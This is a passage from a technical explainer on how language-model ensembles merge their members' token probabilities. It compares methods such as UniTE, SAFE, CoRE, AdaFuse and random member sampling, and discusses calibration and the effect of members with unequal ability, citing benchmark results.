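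Several methods try to improve the mapping. UniTE, also from 2024, merges only the most probable tokens from each member and rescales the probabilities over this short list. This saves computation but sharpens the distribution of any model that had spread its probability over tokens outside the list. EVA learns a mapping between vocabularies from the tokens they share. Lobodziec (2025), in *LLMEnsembleEval*, notes that tokenizers mark a leading space with different characters, so " Answer" from one model does not match " Answer" from another until the software converts the marks to the same character.

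Converting every model's probabilities to bytes, the units in which computers store characters, avoids the mismatch. All the models then assign probabilities to the same 256 values, and none is left in the middle of another's token. The conversion takes extra computation at every step.

### Merging steps and merging whole texts

Even when models share an alphabet, merging their probabilities step by step is different from merging their probabilities for whole texts. Suppose two models complete "My favourite person is". Both start with "a" at probability 0.6 or "Carl" at 0.4, and both always continue "Carl" with "Sagan". After "a", the first model gives "physicist" 0.9, the second gives "novelist" 0.9, and both give "great guy" 0.1.

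A logarithmic average at each step gives "a" a probability of 0.6. After that, "great guy" is the only continuation that both models allow, so the ensemble writes "a great guy" 60% of the time. Over whole texts, each model gives "a great guy" a probability of 0.06 and "Carl Sagan" 0.40, so the logarithmic average, rescaled to sum to 1, gives "a great guy" 0.13 and "Carl Sagan" 0.87. The results differ because rescaling at every step discards the low probability that both models gave to the only continuation they shared.

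Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed the effect with GPT-2, using the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions by merging whole texts and by merging step by step, then compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 for whole texts and 0.09 for step by step.

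Merging whole texts exactly is impossible because there are infinitely many of them, so Chan and colleagues approximate it at the byte level. Their method extends several partial texts at once and weights each one to correct for the difference between the probabilities used to sample it and the ensemble's. When the weights become too unequal, the method copies the texts with high weights and drops the others. Using more texts brings the result closer to the true average.

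In their tests, ensembles consistently beat the best single model. Averages that give an output high probability only when every member does, such as the logarithmic average, beat the linear average. A better approximation could also improve the results. Differences in scale remain, so a member with inflated logits still has too much weight in a logarithmic average of whole texts.

### Choosing when to merge

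SAFE, the method that Yun and colleagues propose, merges only at selected tokens. The strongest member drafts five tokens, and the other members check them in a single pass. The ensemble merges at the first token that meets two conditions:

- The text before it ends at a token boundary for every member, so no member has to continue from a fragment.
- The members do not clearly support the drafted token. Support is clear if it is every checking member's favourite, or if its average probability exceeds 0.5.

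The table shows results for InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote out their reasoning. MATH500 is a set of 500 math problems, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better single model | 74.8% | 91.8% | 76.9% |
| UniTE, merging at every token | 59.6% | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| UniTE with SAFE | 77.4% | 92.0% | 77.8% |
| GaC, merging when the main model is below 0.5 | 74.2% | 91.3% | 77.0% |
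| GaC with SAFE | 76.0% | 91.4% | 77.1% |

With SAFE, UniTE merged only 4% of the tokens on MATH500 and 13% on MMLU-Redux. Merging at every token did no harm when the models answered MMLU questions directly with a letter, so the losses came from the longer texts.

Mismatched tokenizers may not fully explain why merging models at every token can lower accuracy. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split almost all common words the same way, yet merging them at every token lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 85.9% for the better model to 80.0%. SAFE recovered only part of the loss, reaching 84.1%. Unequal confidence could explain some of the loss, but the experiments did not test that.

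SAFE does not correct unequal confidence. In the sum above, if A drafts "14", its average probability of 0.585 is over the limit, so the ensemble keeps it without merging. If B drafts "15", the ensemble merges and replaces it with "14". Yun and colleagues prove that their check for clear support gives the same choice as the full average, so a model that dominates the average also dominates the result under SAFE.

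When no token averages above 0.5, the method applies a step called sharpening. One version adds the probabilities of longer tokens to a drafted token that begins them, so "Inc" at 0.45 would also receive the 0.45 of "Incorrect". Another version uses the logarithmic average. Over the three question sets in the table, UniTE with SAFE averaged 81.9% without sharpening, 82.4% with the first version and 82.7% with the second. Sharpening combines probability that was split among different spellings, but it does not make a 0.9 from one model mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

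### Reducing the weight of outliers

CoRE, described by Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, changes the weights at each step instead. One model serves as the main model, and the others are assistants whose probabilities the software maps to its vocabulary. For each token $v$, CoRE measures how far member $i$'s probability lies from the plain average $p^*$ and turns the distance into a consistency score:

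$$s_i(v) = e^{-|p_i(v) - p^*(v)|/\sigma},$$

with $\sigma = 0.5$ in the main tests. It multiplies each assistant's token probabilities by these scores, which reduces the influence of tokens that the mapping has probably misplaced. In one example, the ensemble had written "epineph" and an assistant correctly favoured "rine". The mapping turned this into an "r" with a space before it, which won the plain average. CoRE reduced its weight, and the ensemble completed "epinephrine".

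Each member also gets an overall weight,

$$w_i \propto \frac{\sum_v s_i(v)}{H(p_i)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the member's probabilities are. With two members, the sums in the numerator are equal, because both models are always the same distance from their average. The weights then depend only on entropy. In the sum above, with B's last 0.20 on a single number, B's entropy is seven times A's, so A gets 88% of the weight. For an overconfident A, this is the opposite of what calibration would do.

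Zeng and colleagues justify the entropy term by showing that correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones on PIQA, a set of common-sense questions. That supports using entropy to compare one model's answers, but it does not show that two models' entropies are on the same scale. Including the term still raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, so among the models tested, the one with lower entropy was probably more reliable in most cases.

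Adding CoRE to four existing methods of mapping vocabularies raised the ensembles' average score on six benchmarks by 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three. The two-model ensembles then averaged between 64.6 and 65.7, and the three-model ensembles between 65.5 and 65.8. Choosing the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 65.3, so most of the improvement recovered what merging without CoRE had lost.

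CoRE helps most clearly when an ensemble includes a weak model or a faulty vocabulary mapping. When Zeng and colleagues merged the best model with the worst, adding CoRE to the three methods whose scores had dropped most raised those scores by an average of 5.7 points on Natural Questions and 9.4 on TriviaQA. When they corrupted a fifth of the vocabulary mapping, ensembles lost 4.3 points without CoRE and 0.4 with it.

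### Merging word by word

*AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids mapping vocabularies by having each member propose whole words. A member can propose up to three words, as long as the gap in probability between its two most probable tokens at the start of a word is at least 0.7. If the gap is smaller, the proposal ends and the ensemble compares the candidates. Every member scores every candidate by its average log-probability per token, and the candidate with the highest mean score is added to the text.

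The same limit of 0.7 applies to the raw probabilities of every member. In the sum above, A's gap is 0.94, so its proposal could continue past "14", while B's gap of 0.40 would end its proposal. The final comparison uses the cross-scoring described earlier, which removes a constant offset between models but still gives more weight to the more peaked model. Here it again selects "14".

AdaFuse combined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and averaged 63.2 over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and translation. The best earlier ensemble method averaged 59.2, and Llama alone averaged 57.9. On GSM8K, however, AdaFuse scored 79.2%, below the 81.1% that Llama scored alone. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of Mistral, which scored 61.7%.

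### Drawing one model at random

If an ensemble samples its tokens, it doesn't have to compute the linear average at all. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, pick one member at random for each token, with a chance equal to its weight $\lambda_i$, and draw the token from that member alone. The probability of writing token $v$ is then

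$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i(v),$$

which is exactly the weighted linear average. Only one model has to run at each step, apart from reading any text that the others have written since its last turn. In the tests, this was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running every model in turn, with about the same accuracy.

The harm from peaked probabilities also depends heavily on how the ensemble picks its tokens. If it samples with equal weights, A and B each write about half the tokens, however confident they are. In the sum above, the ensemble writes "14" 58.5% of the time and "15" 31.5% of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "14" every time, and the shortcut no longer works because finding the maximum requires the whole average. Sampling therefore limits an overconfident member's advantage without removing it, but it sometimes picks tokens that have a low average probability.

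### Correcting confidence before merging

SAFE, CoRE, AdaFuse and the random-choice method all use the members' raw probabilities. Their results therefore don't show whether calibrating the members first would help.

Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this with GaC. They weighted each model by its accuracy on MMLU minus its ECE, and found no significant difference from equal weights. But the test was weak. If accuracy and ECE are both on a scale from 0 to 1, the three larger models would have had nearly identical weights, between 33% and 34% each, and the smaller models would have had weights of 39%, 37% and 24%. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so this method would reduce the weight of an underconfident model as much as that of an overconfident one. Calibration would instead sharpen the underconfident model's probabilities and flatten the overconfident model's.

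Speech recognition research addresses this problem more directly, because it often combines two very different models. A speech model estimates which words fit the sound, and a language model estimates which words make a plausible sentence. *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) states that the two models' token scores "cannot be directly compared", and gives the language model more weight when the speech model is uncertain.

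UADF, the method Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *It's Never Too Late*, merges the token scores of a speech model and a language model. According to the survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), it first calibrates both models' logits to counteract overconfidence, then sets the weights at each step based on the language model's uncertainty. This order makes sense because uncertainty measured from inflated logits would be too low. But the speech model has information that the language model lacks, so success in this setting would be only indirect evidence for merging two chat models that read the same prompt.

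A simpler approach fits the relative scale directly. *LLMs and Speech* (2026) looks for the text $y$ that maximises

$$\log P_{\text{speech}}(y) + \lambda \log P_{\text{language}}(y),$$

where $\lambda$ is a tuned number. If the models' vocabularies differ, the language model's score enters only when a word is complete. Applied to the sum above, with $\lambda$ on B's log-probabilities, this rule picks "15" once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.2. A builder could tune such a number on the accuracy of finished answers, without calibrating either model for the next token.

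### Members of similar ability

Merging tends to work best when the members are about equally good. Yu and colleagues combined leading open models from several dates in 2023 and 2024, and found relative gains of 3% to 4% over the best member except when one model was far ahead. Lobodziec reproduced two of GaC's published MMLU results to within about a percentage point and tested nine pairs on four benchmarks. Seven pairs beat their better member on MMLU, but only three did so on the harder ARC science questions. The table compares some close and distant pairs from these studies and from AdaFuse:

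| Members and test | Better member | Weaker member | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, average of five tests | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, same tests | 68.3 | 60.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 81.1 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 81.1 | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| Phi-3-mini and GPT-2 medium, MMLU | 70.0 | 26.5 | 70.1 |
| Phi-3-mini and GPT-2 medium, ARC | 53.8 | 21.5 | 41.3 |

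Lobodziec's explanation is that equal weights dilute the stronger model's predictions with the weaker model's noise. Fu and colleagues likewise found that the choice of weights mattered little when the models were similar in ability but a great deal when they were not.

The two GPT-2 rows suggest that the effect of adding a weaker model depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. GPT-2 did no better than chance on MMLU, yet adding it to Phi-3-mini did not lower the MMLU score, while it lowered the ARC score by 12.5 points. MMLU answers are single letters, and GPT-2's probabilities for them may have been almost equal, in which case they would barely change the average. ARC's options are usually scored as whole phrases, and GPT-2 can assign high probability to the way a phrase continues even when it can't answer the science question. Lobodziec did not measure the models' confidence,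 so this is a guess, but a builder could check it by comparing how peaked each model's probabilities are on the questions it gets wrong.
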